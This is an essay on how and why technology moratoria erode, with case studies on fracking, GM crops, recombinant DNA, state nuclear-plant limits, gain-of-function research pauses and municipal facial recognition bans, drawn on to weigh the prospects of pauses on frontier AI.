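# Why technology moratoria erode, and what that predicts for pauses on frontier AI

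## What a technology moratorium is and how one can end

A technology moratorium is a temporary halt to the development or use of a technology, usually while a government, a company or a group of scientists decides whether and how to continue. Governments have halted hydraulic fracturing ("fracking") of shale for gas and the approval of genetically modified crops, and since 2023 researchers and companies have proposed halts for the most capable AI systems. Some such restrictions became permanent law, while others eroded, meaning they weakened or ended before serving their stated purpose.

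Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress*, an American trade-body article about halts to data-centre building, describes a moratorium as a temporary suspension that gives officials time to investigate or to rewrite their rules. England's fracking moratorium is a typical case. In November 2019, after fracking in Lancashire had set off earthquakes, the energy secretary announced a presumption against further consents. The halt would last until "compelling new evidence" addressed concerns about predicting and managing the tremors. DrillOrDrop's *Fracking moratorium a timeline* (2022) points out that the government did not define that phrase. The requirement for such evidence is an exit condition, meaning the stated finding or event that is supposed to end a moratorium.

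A ban lasts until someone repeals it. In July 2019, Oakland, California, became the third US city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition (Toyama, 2019, *Bring on the Technology Bans*). A speaker in Canada's Parliament explained that a proposed halt to police facial recognition was a moratorium instead, because it would allow time to investigate whether the technology was appropriate at all and then to put safeguards in place (openparliament.ca).

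A moratorium can turn into a permanent ban. An RSIS (2024) commentary on arms control gives the example of nuclear testing, where moratoria preceded the negotiation of the test-ban treaty. In England, a bill of November 2026 would permanently block fracking (Holder, 2026, *Energy Independence Bill*).

A pause is a moratorium on developing or training AI systems above some level of capability. The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Why They're Worried* (2023), an interview study of experts who signed, found that they disagreed about the letter and the risks but wanted their field to slow down. Other proposals replace the fixed term with an exit condition. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a halt that ends when humanity has "justified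 confidence" that advanced AI will not cause catastrophe, which might take decades.

### Facial recognition and frontier AI training

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image, converts its features into a string of numbers, and compares that string with the strings for other faces. It gives each comparison a similarity score, and the operator sets the minimum score that counts as a possible match. A lower minimum catches more of the people police want but also flags more people by mistake.

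In retrospective facial recognition, police take an existing image, such as a still from a shop camera, and compare it with a database after the event. In live facial recognition, cameras scan everyone who walks past and software checks each face against a watchlist. If there is a match, nearby officers receive an alert and decide whether to stop the person. Even a low error rate can produce many false alerts when cameras scan large crowds. If the software wrongly flagged one passer-by in 10,000, a camera that scanned 100,000 people would produce about ten false alerts. Police still value the tool. London's Metropolitan Police attributed 962 arrests to live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, according to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*.

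Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such a model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm shifts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. Developers repeat this over trillions of fragments, on many thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. They then train the model on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the behaviour that scored well more likely.

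A pause on pretraining alone would leave developers free to improve their existing models. Chips are easier to monitor than those improvements. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses an agreement in which each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips, training runs take place only in audited clusters, and safety research continues.

### Ways a restriction ends or weakens

The simplest way for a moratorium to end is repeal, when the body that made the rule, or its successor, withdraws it. A law with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless legislators renew it. Legislators can also keep a restriction but add exceptions until it restricts little. Widening exceptions may be part of the design. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, for example, would allow narrow AI for biology and medicine from the start and permit more as understanding improves. Legislators can also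 replace the prohibition with a rule that permits the activity under conditions, such as a licence, a warrant or a label.

A moratorium can end through preemption, when a higher level of government overrides the lower one that imposed it. In 1998 France suspended approval of three strains of genetically modified maize that the European Union had already cleared, and in March 2000 the EU's highest court ruled that France had no right to do so, according to *Dispute Settlement*, a Canadian chronology of the trade conflict.

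A restriction can also fail without any change to its text if people circumvent it, which means getting the restricted result by a route that the rule does not cover or that nobody polices. *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* (Hayhurst, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a British energy minister confirmed that the government would not ban lower-volume fracking, which he distinguished from fracking for shale gas. That distinction leaves a loophole if the smaller volumes carry the risk that the rule was meant to address; otherwise it is a sensible boundary.

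A moratorium also fails if it isn't enforced, even when its wording has no gaps. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, a study of why American reforms last or fail, Patashnik and Zelizer (2013) use Reconstruction after the Civil War as an extreme example of weak enforcement. Constitutional amendments remained in force but no longer protected Black voters once federal troops had left the South and the courts had become unsympathetic.

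### Erosion, or a condition fulfilled?

A moratorium that ends because its exit condition is met has served its purpose rather than eroded. But pressure to end it often builds around the time the condition is met.

The European Union stopped approving genetically modified crops in October 1998. In June 1999 ministers from five member states declared that they would suspend new approvals until the EU adopted rules on labelling and tracing. In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina opened a trade dispute over the halt, which industry estimated was costing American maize growers about $300 million a year in exports (Congressional Research Service, *Agricultural Biotechnology*). Approvals resumed on 19 May 2004 with Bt-11, an insect-resistant sweetcorn (Scott, *Euro GM moratorium ends*). (The Congressional Research Service names a different maize but the same month.) *No GMOs in our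 fields or on our tables*, by the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, attributes the end of the halt to the new labelling and tracing law. The wording of the 1999 declaration supports this account, on which the halt did not erode but ended because its condition was met. But the trade dispute was already a year old when approvals resumed, and the European Commission approved Bt-11 only after the member states had failed to agree on whether it was safe. Nobody can say when approvals would have resumed without the complaint.

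England's fracking moratorium is easier to classify. Its exit condition concerned earthquakes, but Liz Truss's government lifted it in September 2022, citing energy security after Russia had cut gas deliveries, as DW's *UK lifts fracking ban in England* (2022) reported. A review the government had commissioned from the British Geological Survey concluded that forecasting large earthquakes "remained a scientific challenge", according to DrillOrDrop's *Government says people living near fracking sites should tolerate more risk* (2022). Bob Ward objected in the Grantham Research Institute's *Statement in response to UK government decision to lift the moratorium* that the review offered no conclusive evidence against damaging tremors. This counts as erosion because the government lifted the moratorium without meeting its exit condition, though Rishi Sunak restored it on his second day as prime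 minister.

Lifting the moratorium was not necessarily a mistake. In *UK Government reimposes moratorium on hydraulic fracturing in England*, the drilling company Cuadrilla complained that quarrying, mining and geothermal energy also cause tremors but carry on under ordinary rules. Cuadrilla overstated its support from the Geological Survey, which had written only that consistent targets across energy industries "could be considered". Still, if the comparison is sound, the condition was flawed, and a government that ignored it was correcting a blunt rule. Someone who thinks fracking is riskier than quarrying will see the same decision as a failure of restraint.

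Sometimes only some of the conditions for ending a moratorium are met. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Facial recognition moratorium briefing 2* (2020) argued that a Canadian moratorium should stay in place if the software met standards for bias and accuracy but data protection still fell short. Patashnik and Zelizer doubt that policymakers will agree on when the reasons for a restriction have lapsed if it was a response to a crisis and had no stated condition for ending.

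### Why restrictions might erode

The usual explanation starts with who gains and who loses. The economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, because each of them benefits whether or not they help. Olson (2008) explains in *collective action* that a member who acts alone collects a tenth of the shared benefit in a group of ten identical members, but only a millionth in a group of a million. Two large firms will therefore lobby where a million consumers mostly will not. Large groups can organise only if, like trade unions, they have what Olson calls selective incentives (rewards or penalties that depend on taking part).

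This suggests that a few companies with a product to sell will fight a moratorium for longer than a slightly safer public will defend it. Toyama makes this point about technology firms, whose lobbying costs are trivial compared with their profits and who can wait until activists tire. If so, restrictions should erode sooner when the losses fall on a few organised groups. This prediction is wrong if such restrictions last as long as those that no organised group opposes. Some cases already fit it poorly. Patashnik and Zelizer note, for example, that the Clean Air Act became entrenched even though its benefits were spread thinly over the public.

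*The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) went further, claiming that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when lorries were taking freight from railways. The limits were looser where farmers owned many lorries, where roads were better, and where railway hauls were long, so that lorries competed less with trains. These factors accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel lorries but only a quarter for six-wheel ones. That is weak support for so general a claim, and an essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

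An industry may want a restriction if it hurts rivals more, a possibility that Stigler's argument emphasizes more than Olson's. If Stigler is right, moratoria that last should tend to benefit some business. A long-lasting moratorium that hurt every firm in its field and helped no firm elsewhere would be evidence against his argument.

Another explanation is that the public loses interest. Anthony Downs described this pattern in a 1972 article that *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length. Experts worry about a problem before the public notices it. Then a dramatic event alarms people and makes them confident that a solution is near. They later realise what they would have to give up for that solution, and interest declines. The issue then gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals. If erosion works this way, restrictions should weaken after news coverage has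 fallen. Reversals at the height of public argument would be evidence against this explanation.

Downs thought that the institutions and programmes created at the peak of attention "almost always persist" after attention fades. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, checked this against 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. In the five policy areas where they could compare before and after, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. However, they measured agencies, which have staff and budgets to defend, and a moratorium often creates neither.

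Whether a restriction survives fading public attention may depend on which side has to act. A ban with no expiry date stays in force unless its opponents assemble a majority to repeal it, so inattention helps preserve it. If the ban has a sunset clause, its supporters must assemble a majority to renew it, which is harder once the public has lost interest. England's fracking moratorium rested on a ministerial statement, so one government could drop it and the next could restore it within five weeks. Under the 2026 bill, an opponent would need an act of Parliament to end the ban.

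The best evidence for inertia comes from *How long do policy changes matter*, economist Freitas-Groff's summary of a study of more than 800 state policies that Americans voted on in close referendums since 1900. Because the votes were close, comparing the measures that passed with those that failed is close to a random experiment. A century later, just under 80 percent of the measures that passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that failed. The explanation that best fit the data was that people stopped thinking about the issue. Policies that affected more people, or had drawn more news coverage before the vote, persisted less.

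Patashnik and Zelizer are less optimistic. They argue that a reform lasts when it creates groups with a stake in keeping it, and is in danger when it takes something from an organised group to give everyone else a small benefit, as a moratorium commonly does. The inertia explanation nevertheless predicts that, among restrictions facing similar opposition, those with an expiry date should end more often than those without one. If both kinds end at the same rate, the burden of acting matters little.

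### Why durability needs a denominator

Testing any of this requires a count of all the restrictions that governments passed, including the ones nobody writes about any more. Ten repeals would be most of twelve bans but only 5% of two hundred. People probably overestimate how often technology bans end, because a repeal makes news and a ban staying in place does not. On the Niskanen Center's podcast, Eric Patashnik described the opposite error about government programmes, which people believe are immortal because they see the survivors and forget the ones that ended.

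How often moratoria fail also depends on what counts as failure. Patashnik cited research on federal programmes which found that, in each of its first ten years, a programme has about a 1 percent chance of being terminated and a 4 to 5 percent chance of being either terminated or changed in form. Over the decade, roughly one programme in ten is terminated, and between a third and two fifths are terminated or changed. Those were spending programmes, which have recipients to defend them, so the rates may not carry over to prohibitions. Age matters too, because a ban passed in 2025 has had little time to fail, and counting it as a survivor alongside one from 2019 would overstate how well bans last.

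## Earlier moratoria: gene splicing, nuclear plants and dangerous viruses, 1974 to 2025

### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments with DNA. Biologists had recently learned to cut DNA with enzymes that leave matching ends, so that pieces from different species could join. A researcher could put the joined, or recombinant, DNA into bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which copied it as they multiplied. Some *E. coli* strains live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including ones that cause disease, so a new gene might spread from a laboratory through people, animals or plants.

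Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked for a halt to two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For experiments with ordinary animal DNA, they asked only for careful thought. The halt would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The group also called for an international meeting early the next year, which in practice set a date for reviewing the moratorium. They conceded that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

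Paul Berg, who chaired the group, had given up a tumour-virus experiment two years earlier. Time's *Doomsday* reports that he then learned that some of the scientists requesting plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria copy) were planning much the same experiment. Many scientists protested against the letter, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Complying was fairly easy because the halt covered a narrow set of experiments for a few months, and no company yet had a product to protect. Herbert Boyer, one of the signatories, did not co-found the biotechnology firm Genentech until 1976. By contrast, the 2023 call for a six-month AI pause concerned a technology that companies were already selling.

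In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They decided that most gene-splicing work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, chiefly the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. A few of the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines for the research it paid for, with four levels of physical containment and a list of forbidden experiments. The feared accidents did not happen, and from 1979 NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages, until most experiments needed few special precautions.

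The moratorium ended at Asilomar after seven months, although it is debatable whether the condition for lifting it had been met. Scientists still had little data on the hazards. They had agreed on ways to contain the molecules, which was the other way to meet the condition, but the weakened bacteria they planned to use had mostly not been developed. The people who judged the precautions adequate also had experiments of their own on hold. Later experience supported their judgement, but they could not have known that at the time.

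In July 1976, when Harvard was planning a laboratory for riskier recombinant DNA work, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment. The council later extended it, and a board of residents, none of whom worked with recombinant DNA, spent months hearing from scientists on both sides. The board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and in February 1977 the council wrote that into a city ordinance. The board had nothing to gain from the experiments but came to much the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar, which makes it harder to dismiss the scientists' decision as self-interested.

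The rules that replaced the moratorium have lasted far longer than the moratorium. NIH (2026) did not propose replacing its guidelines until August 2026. Its draft policy would extend oversight to all biological hazards and cut paperwork for low-risk research.

### State limits on new nuclear plants

Rhode Island restricted nuclear plant construction in 1974, and California followed in 1976. *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* (2026), a summary by the pro-nuclear Nuclear Innovation Alliance, gives the lack of a federal repository for nuclear waste as a primary reason. Cost overruns and safety also mattered, especially after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

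The U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024) counts 16 states that have restricted nuclear power since the 1970s. Minnesota prohibits new reactors outright, Rhode Island and Vermont require the legislature's approval, and Massachusetts sets several conditions, including a statewide vote. Many of the laws are moratoria in the strict sense, written to end once the waste can be disposed of permanently. Wisconsin's law, for example, barred regulators from authorising a plant unless they found that a facility had enough capacity for the waste, according to a Wisconsin Legislature memo.

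For four decades, no state repealed its restriction on new nuclear plants. Then Wisconsin repealed its restriction in 2016, followed by Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022. In Illinois, Governor J. B. Pritzker vetoed a repeal in 2023 but agreed to a compromise later that year, according to Morgan Lewis' *US States Continue to Generate Nuclear Legislation* (2025). The compromise allowed new reactors of up to 300 megawatts, about a third the size of a conventional one. Pritzker signed a law removing that limit in January 2026. New Jersey lifted its restriction that April, according to Nuclear News' *Gov. Sherrill, PSEG CEO talk N.J. nuclear expansion* (2026).

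DSIRE's *Nuclear Energy Restrictions* (2026) lists ten states that still had restrictions in April 2026: California, Connecticut, Hawaii, Maine, Massachusetts, Minnesota, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Vermont. New York's restriction covers only part of Long Island and Queens, and Connecticut's allows construction at its existing plant. Six of the 16 states that had restrictions, or 38 percent, have repealed them. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance puts the share at "almost half", but it counts 14 states in total.

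The United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from power plants. Repeal therefore counts as erosion in states whose moratoria were meant to last until the waste could be disposed of. New Jersey's old law required a disposal method approved by federal regulators, which no developer could provide. Its new law accepts safe storage instead. Supporters can reasonably say that the old condition let a federal failure block new plants, and that operators have stored spent fuel at their plants for decades. Opponents can answer that the condition was meant to stop utilities from producing more waste with nowhere to send it. An Illinois campaigner made that objection around 2009 in Electricity Forum's *Nuclear lobby goes 0-6 in overturning state bans*.

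As that headline suggests, the industry had tried to overturn six state bans at about that time and failed in each case. Its lobbying since then has been heavy and one-sided. The Climate and Development Lab's *Nuking Renewables?* (2026), by graduate students at Brown University, examined lobbying records and testimony on pro-nuclear bills in seven states in 2025. Utilities, business associations, the nuclear industry, conservative groups and trade unions took 261 positions in favour of the bills and only 7 against. Most of those bills were not repeals, and only three of the seven states had ever restricted nuclear plants, so the figures are better evidence of the political climate than of what caused any particular repeal. Mancur Olson's account of organised interests would predict this imbalance. But the industry was organised in 2009 too, so lobbying alone cannot explain the timing of the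 repeals.

New nuclear plants had become more valuable. Tomich (2026), in *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch*, describes how nuclear power had been losing to cheap wind and gas while demand for electricity barely grew. Illinois twice rescued existing reactors with subsidies. Data centres then pushed up demand, and states with carbon-reduction targets struggled to add enough wind and solar power. Support for nuclear energy among Democrats rose from 34 percent in 2016 to 46 percent in 2025. The earlier repeals came before most of the data-centre boom, and the Department of Energy says their supporters cited the climate, the economy and jobs in places where coal plants were closing.

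The Climate and Development Lab found seven arguments that recurred in testimony for the 2025 bills: carbon targets, energy costs, reliability, national security, innovation, economic development and agreement with federal policy. A solution to the waste problem was not among them. Legislators seem to have stopped treating waste as decisive once they wanted the electricity more.

The state restrictions on new nuclear plants may have gone forty years without a repeal partly because few developers wanted to build, so the laws had little effect and gave people little reason to attack them. The R Street Institute's *State and Local Permitting Restrictions on Nuclear Power* points out that developers rarely build new nuclear plants anywhere in the country. R Street, which favours fewer restrictions, infers that the laws did reduce construction, because 12 restricted states had 27 percent of the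 country's electricity customers but only 15 percent of its reactors. Its own table weakens the inference, since the same states produced 29 percent of the country's nuclear power between 2001 and 2023.

Repeal did not immediately lead to construction either. Kentucky's legislature passed nothing further on nuclear power for several years, then between 2022 and 2024 created an authority to develop it, according to GAIN (2025), a federal nuclear programme. Only three months after lifting its restriction, New Jersey passed a law to procure at least 1,100 megawatts of new nuclear capacity, according to *New Jersey launches procurement process for new nuclear* (World Nuclear News, 2026).

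Some restrictions have stayed in place even though demand has returned. According to Kaufman (2026), in *States Are Lifting Bans On Nuclear Power*, a study for Hawaii concluded in December 2025 that the state should keep its moratorium. California has kept its 1976 law even though electricity there costs about 80 percent more than the national average, but a bill introduced in February 2026 would exempt some newer reactor designs.

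### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. In the controversial kind, researchers make a virus deadlier or better at spreading so they can learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic and how to prepare for them. The altered virus could escape. In 2012 two groups reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets through the air, and the reaction led to a year-long moratorium on such work, as Akst recounts in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

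In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy. Officials allowed six months for advice from scientists and three for writing the policy, and hoped to finish within a year.

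The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research was only partly binding. Work under government contracts stopped, but scientists with grants were only asked to stop voluntarily, according to the U.S. Government's answers to common questions (November 2014). NIH initially identified 18 projects that might be affected. The head of an agency could make an exception for research urgently needed for public health or national security. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported that when the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins said the agency had funded some gain-of-function experiments throughout.

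The funding pause on gain-of-function research lasted three years and two months. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review framework, and NIH lifted the pause the same day (NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017)). Under the framework, a multidisciplinary panel reviewed proposals that might create or use an enhanced version of a potential pandemic pathogen. To count as a potential pandemic pathogen, a pathogen had to be likely both to spread uncontrollably and to cause serious illness or death.

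The pause succeeded by its own terms because the government adopted a policy, but a government can do that without establishing that the research is worth the risk. One biologist told Scientific American that he still expected the research to do more harm than good. Others welcomed the framework but thought it left open questions such as how to publish dangerous findings responsibly, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*.

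The restriction came back in a stronger form. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader oversight policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before it was due, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was ready. It gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, but they took 441.

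*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turned the core of this moratorium into a ban. It prohibits federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including those that make an agent spread more easily or that recreate an extinct one, if the work could have serious consequences for society. An independent body must review any research that might fall under the ban before an agency can fund it. The suspension also continues until agencies have set up these reviews and issued their own guidance, which is due by January 2027. These conditions replaced the original condition for ending the suspension and are more demanding.

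Scientists disagree about whether this is an improvement. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would weaken the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It also quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing advocate of stricter rules, who thinks the vague wording could make the policy either too lax or too strict. The funding ban also does not cover privately funded research, an obvious loophole that the policy leaves to future regulation or legislation.

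### How the cases compare

| Moratorium | Who imposed it | Exit condition | Who bore the cost | Duration | How it ended | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists, voluntarily | Better evaluation of hazards, or ways to contain them | The same scientists | 7 months | Asilomar agreement, then NIH guidelines | Arguably, on containment |
| Cambridge, 1976 | City council | Review by a board of residents | University researchers | 7 months | City ordinance allowing the work with safeguards | Yes |
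| State nuclear limits, from 1974 | Legislatures and voters | Often permanent disposal of waste | Utilities and reactor builders, though few wanted to build | Over 30 years in Wisconsin; about 50 so far in California | 6 of 16 states repealed; 10 still had limits in April 2026 | No, where it was waste disposal |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Federal government | Adoption of a new policy | Up to 18 projects at first count | 3 years 2 months | Case-by-case review | Yes |
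| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | President | A new policy, later also agency guidance and reviews | 40 projects | Since May 2025 | Partly replaced by a funding ban in July 2026 | In part |

The type of exit condition seems to matter more than the length of the moratorium. In Cambridge and in the 2014 pause, the authority could meet the condition by completing a procedure itself, and did, although the federal government took more than three times as long as planned. The states that restricted nuclear plants made their moratoria depend on a waste repository that only the federal government could provide. It never did, so supporters of nuclear power had to challenge the law itself. When those who want to resume don't control the condition, it is harder to satisfy as a mere formality, but if it stays unmet for long enough, they have more reason to call it unreasonable.

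The virus cases also fit poorly with the idea that small groups with a lot to lose will end a restriction. Virologists had much more at stake than the average citizen, yet the 2014 pause lasted longer than planned and the 2025 suspension became a ban. They depended on government grants, which probably limited their power to resist.

### Is restraint commoner than it looks?

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas thinks that people are too pessimistic about technological restraint, which he defines as a decision to hold back a technology indefinitely. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists several dozen cases of delay or abandonment. For example, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, and the physicist Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. States abandoned most of the roughly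 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered.

Maas argues that these cases are easy to overlook because people remember the weapons that states built and the arms-control treaties that failed, but mostly forget the weapons that were never built. When people do remember one, they tend to assume that it would never have worked, because otherwise the state would have raced to build it. He adds that his list is probably incomplete, because some states must have dropped projects without leaving a public record.

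He may be right, but his list can't show how common restraint is, because he looked for cases of it and did not count the promising technologies that states and companies went ahead with. A fairer test would list the technologies that experts considered promising at the time, regardless of what happened next, and count how many were held back. The nuclear weapons programmes come closest to this, since Maas gives a rough total. With nine nuclear-armed states today, that total implies that about three quarters of the programmes left no lasting arsenal. That is impressive, and better than many people expected in the 1960s. But the other quarter still produced thousands of warheads, which shows the limit of counting decisions one state at a time.

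Another problem is that many abandoned technologies may have been bad ideas. Maas's list includes nuclear-powered aircraft, French hovertrains and a plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to protect American radio communications. When a government drops a project because it is expensive and something else works better, that is little evidence that it would drop one it badly wanted. Maas acknowledges that cost or doubts about feasibility explain some of his cases and that concern about risk, treaties or public opinion was decisive in only "a few". Some of his examples of delay did not involve a decision, such as the five thousand years that weavers went without the flying shuttle because nobody had thought of it.

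In 2015, the state nuclear laws would have looked like strong evidence that restraint lasts, since 16 had passed and none had been repealed. Over the next decade, as new plants became more attractive, six states gave up theirs. The earlier record was mostly evidence of how long restraint lasts when there is little demand for new plants. The ten laws that remain are better evidence for Maas, particularly where electricity is expensive, but they have faced strong demand for only a few years.

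The recombinant DNA and gain-of-function cases have the same weakness as Maas's examples, because they are well known partly because their moratoria were dramatic. Unlike the nuclear laws, they do not come from a complete list, so they can show how a moratorium ends but not how often moratoria fail.

Maas thinks states found it easier to abandon a technology when it needed many years of work with no profitable product along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He judges that these features are absent or weaker in the case of AI, and he does not claim that his history makes restraint on AI likely. The first two features make a technology expensive to continue and limit how many people can continue it. American nuclear construction was in roughly the same position during the decades when no U.S. state repealed its limits.

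## Facial recognition bans and their first reversals, 2019 to 2022

Facial recognition was cheap, and any police force could buy it from several companies, so it faced none of the obstacles that made new nuclear plants easy to give up. Clearview AI, which searches billions of photos copied from social media, gave officers free trials. Still, about two dozen American state and local governments restricted the technology between 2019 and 2021, according to Carrier Management (2022). By the end of July 2022, Virginia and New Orleans had reversed their bans.

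### Why the bans passed when they did

San Francisco passed the first city ban on facial recognition in May 2019, after years of argument that began with automated licence-plate readers. In 2014 a reader mistook Denise Green's car for a stolen one, and police forced her to her knees at gunpoint. The city paid $500,000 to settle the lawsuits that followed. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, describes how officials came to see the plate reader as part of a wider potential for abuse.

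Research on error rates gave opponents of facial recognition a specific argument. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested how accurately software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ classified faces as male or female. The software was 8.1 to 20.6 percentage points less accurate on women's faces than on men's, and 11.8 to 19.2 points less accurate on darker faces than on lighter ones, according to ABA Journal's *As facial recognition software becomes more ubiquitous*. Police use software for a different task, matching one photo with another. The Security Industry Association (SIA), a trade group whose members sell the technology, pointed to research on four matching programs that found no such gap.

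Better evidence came in December 2019, after San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, had passed their bans. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, found high rates of false positives among African Americans and among women, especially Black women, as Burke Connection's *Privacy Advocates Urge Veto* notes. A false positive is a match between two different people, which can put an innocent person under suspicion.

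Supporters of the bans had different objections. Boston and Portland, Oregon, cited unequal error rates in their ordinances, while Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, worried that the technology would become "too good" and turn into "the perfect form of surveillance". As the software improves, the case for a ban weakens if the concern is mistakes but strengthens if the concern is giving police too much power. Politicians mostly emphasised the mistakes, which left their bans open to the reply that the software had improved.

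After a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, facial recognition bans became part of a wider push for police reform. Boston's council voted unanimously for one in June, as Connecticut Public (2020) reported, and Portland's did the same in September. Vermont's governor signed a moratorium in October as part of a police reform bill, one of three such laws the state passed after Floyd's death, according to VTDigger (2020). Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 city bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021, and none in 2022 or the first half of 2023. The first bans came a year before the protests over Floyd's death, but the protests probably explain why so many more followed.

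Many of these bans also took little away from the police. A Boston council committee heard that the city's police did not use facial recognition because they considered it unreliable. The police mainly asked for wording that let them keep BriefCam, a video-analysis program, with its facial recognition switched off. Before Portland's ban, a spokesperson for the mayor said that no city agency had deployed any biometric technology, according to Biometric Update's *Portland and Denver consider bans on municipal agency use of facial recognition*. Mehrotra describes local opposition in San Francisco as minimal.

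In Virginia and New Orleans, by contrast, police had already been using facial recognition, partly in secret, and legislators banned it after journalists found out. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but bans would plausibly be less stable where they took away something the police already had.

### What the rules covered

Most of the rules applied only to government bodies. Portland also banned facial recognition in shops, hotels and other private premises open to the public. The City of Portland's *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities* justified this ban on the grounds that the software routinely misidentified women and people of colour.

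Boston's ban had the strongest enforcement. Anyone could sue over a violation and recover legal fees if they won, and employees who broke the ban could be fired, according to the Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020). Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, people can sue only after giving the city 30 days to correct the problem.

San Francisco had to amend its ban within seven months because the original wording forbade city departments to possess any facial recognition, including phones that unlock when they recognise their owner. In December 2019 the supervisors voted 11–0 to allow devices with a built-in feature that staff could not delete and did not use, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019). Vermont made a similar correction in 2021, when the legislature exempted software that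 investigators used to analyse seized evidence in child sexual exploitation cases. Both places narrowed a rule that was too broad but kept the prohibition.

| Place and date | Who it bound | What it forbade | Main exceptions | Enforcement | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, May 2019 | City departments, except federally regulated airport and port facilities | Obtaining, keeping or using the technology or its results | Results that arrive unrequested; built-in features that staff do not use | Lawsuits, after 30 days' notice | None |
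| Boston, June 2020 | City departments, officials, contractors and vendors | The same, plus agreements for others to use it on the city's behalf | Evidence about a specific crime that the city did not request; unlocking devices; blurring faces; searches for missing children | Lawsuits with legal fees; deletion of data; staff discipline | None |
| Portland, September 2020 | City bureaus and, from January 2021, private premises open to the public | Acquiring or using it, directly or through others | For bureaus: unlocking devices, social media apps and blurring faces | Lawsuits for damages against businesses | None |
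| Vermont, October 2020 | Police throughout the state | Using it | From 2021, seized evidence in child sexual exploitation cases | No specific penalty | None, but ends if the legislature approves use |
| New Orleans, December 2020 | City police | Generating or requesting facial recognition evidence | Evidence that others supply unasked | None mentioned in news reports | None |
| Virginia, in force July 2021 | Local and campus police, but not state police | Buying or deploying it without a state law that authorises it | Airports; blurring faces | No specific penalty | None |

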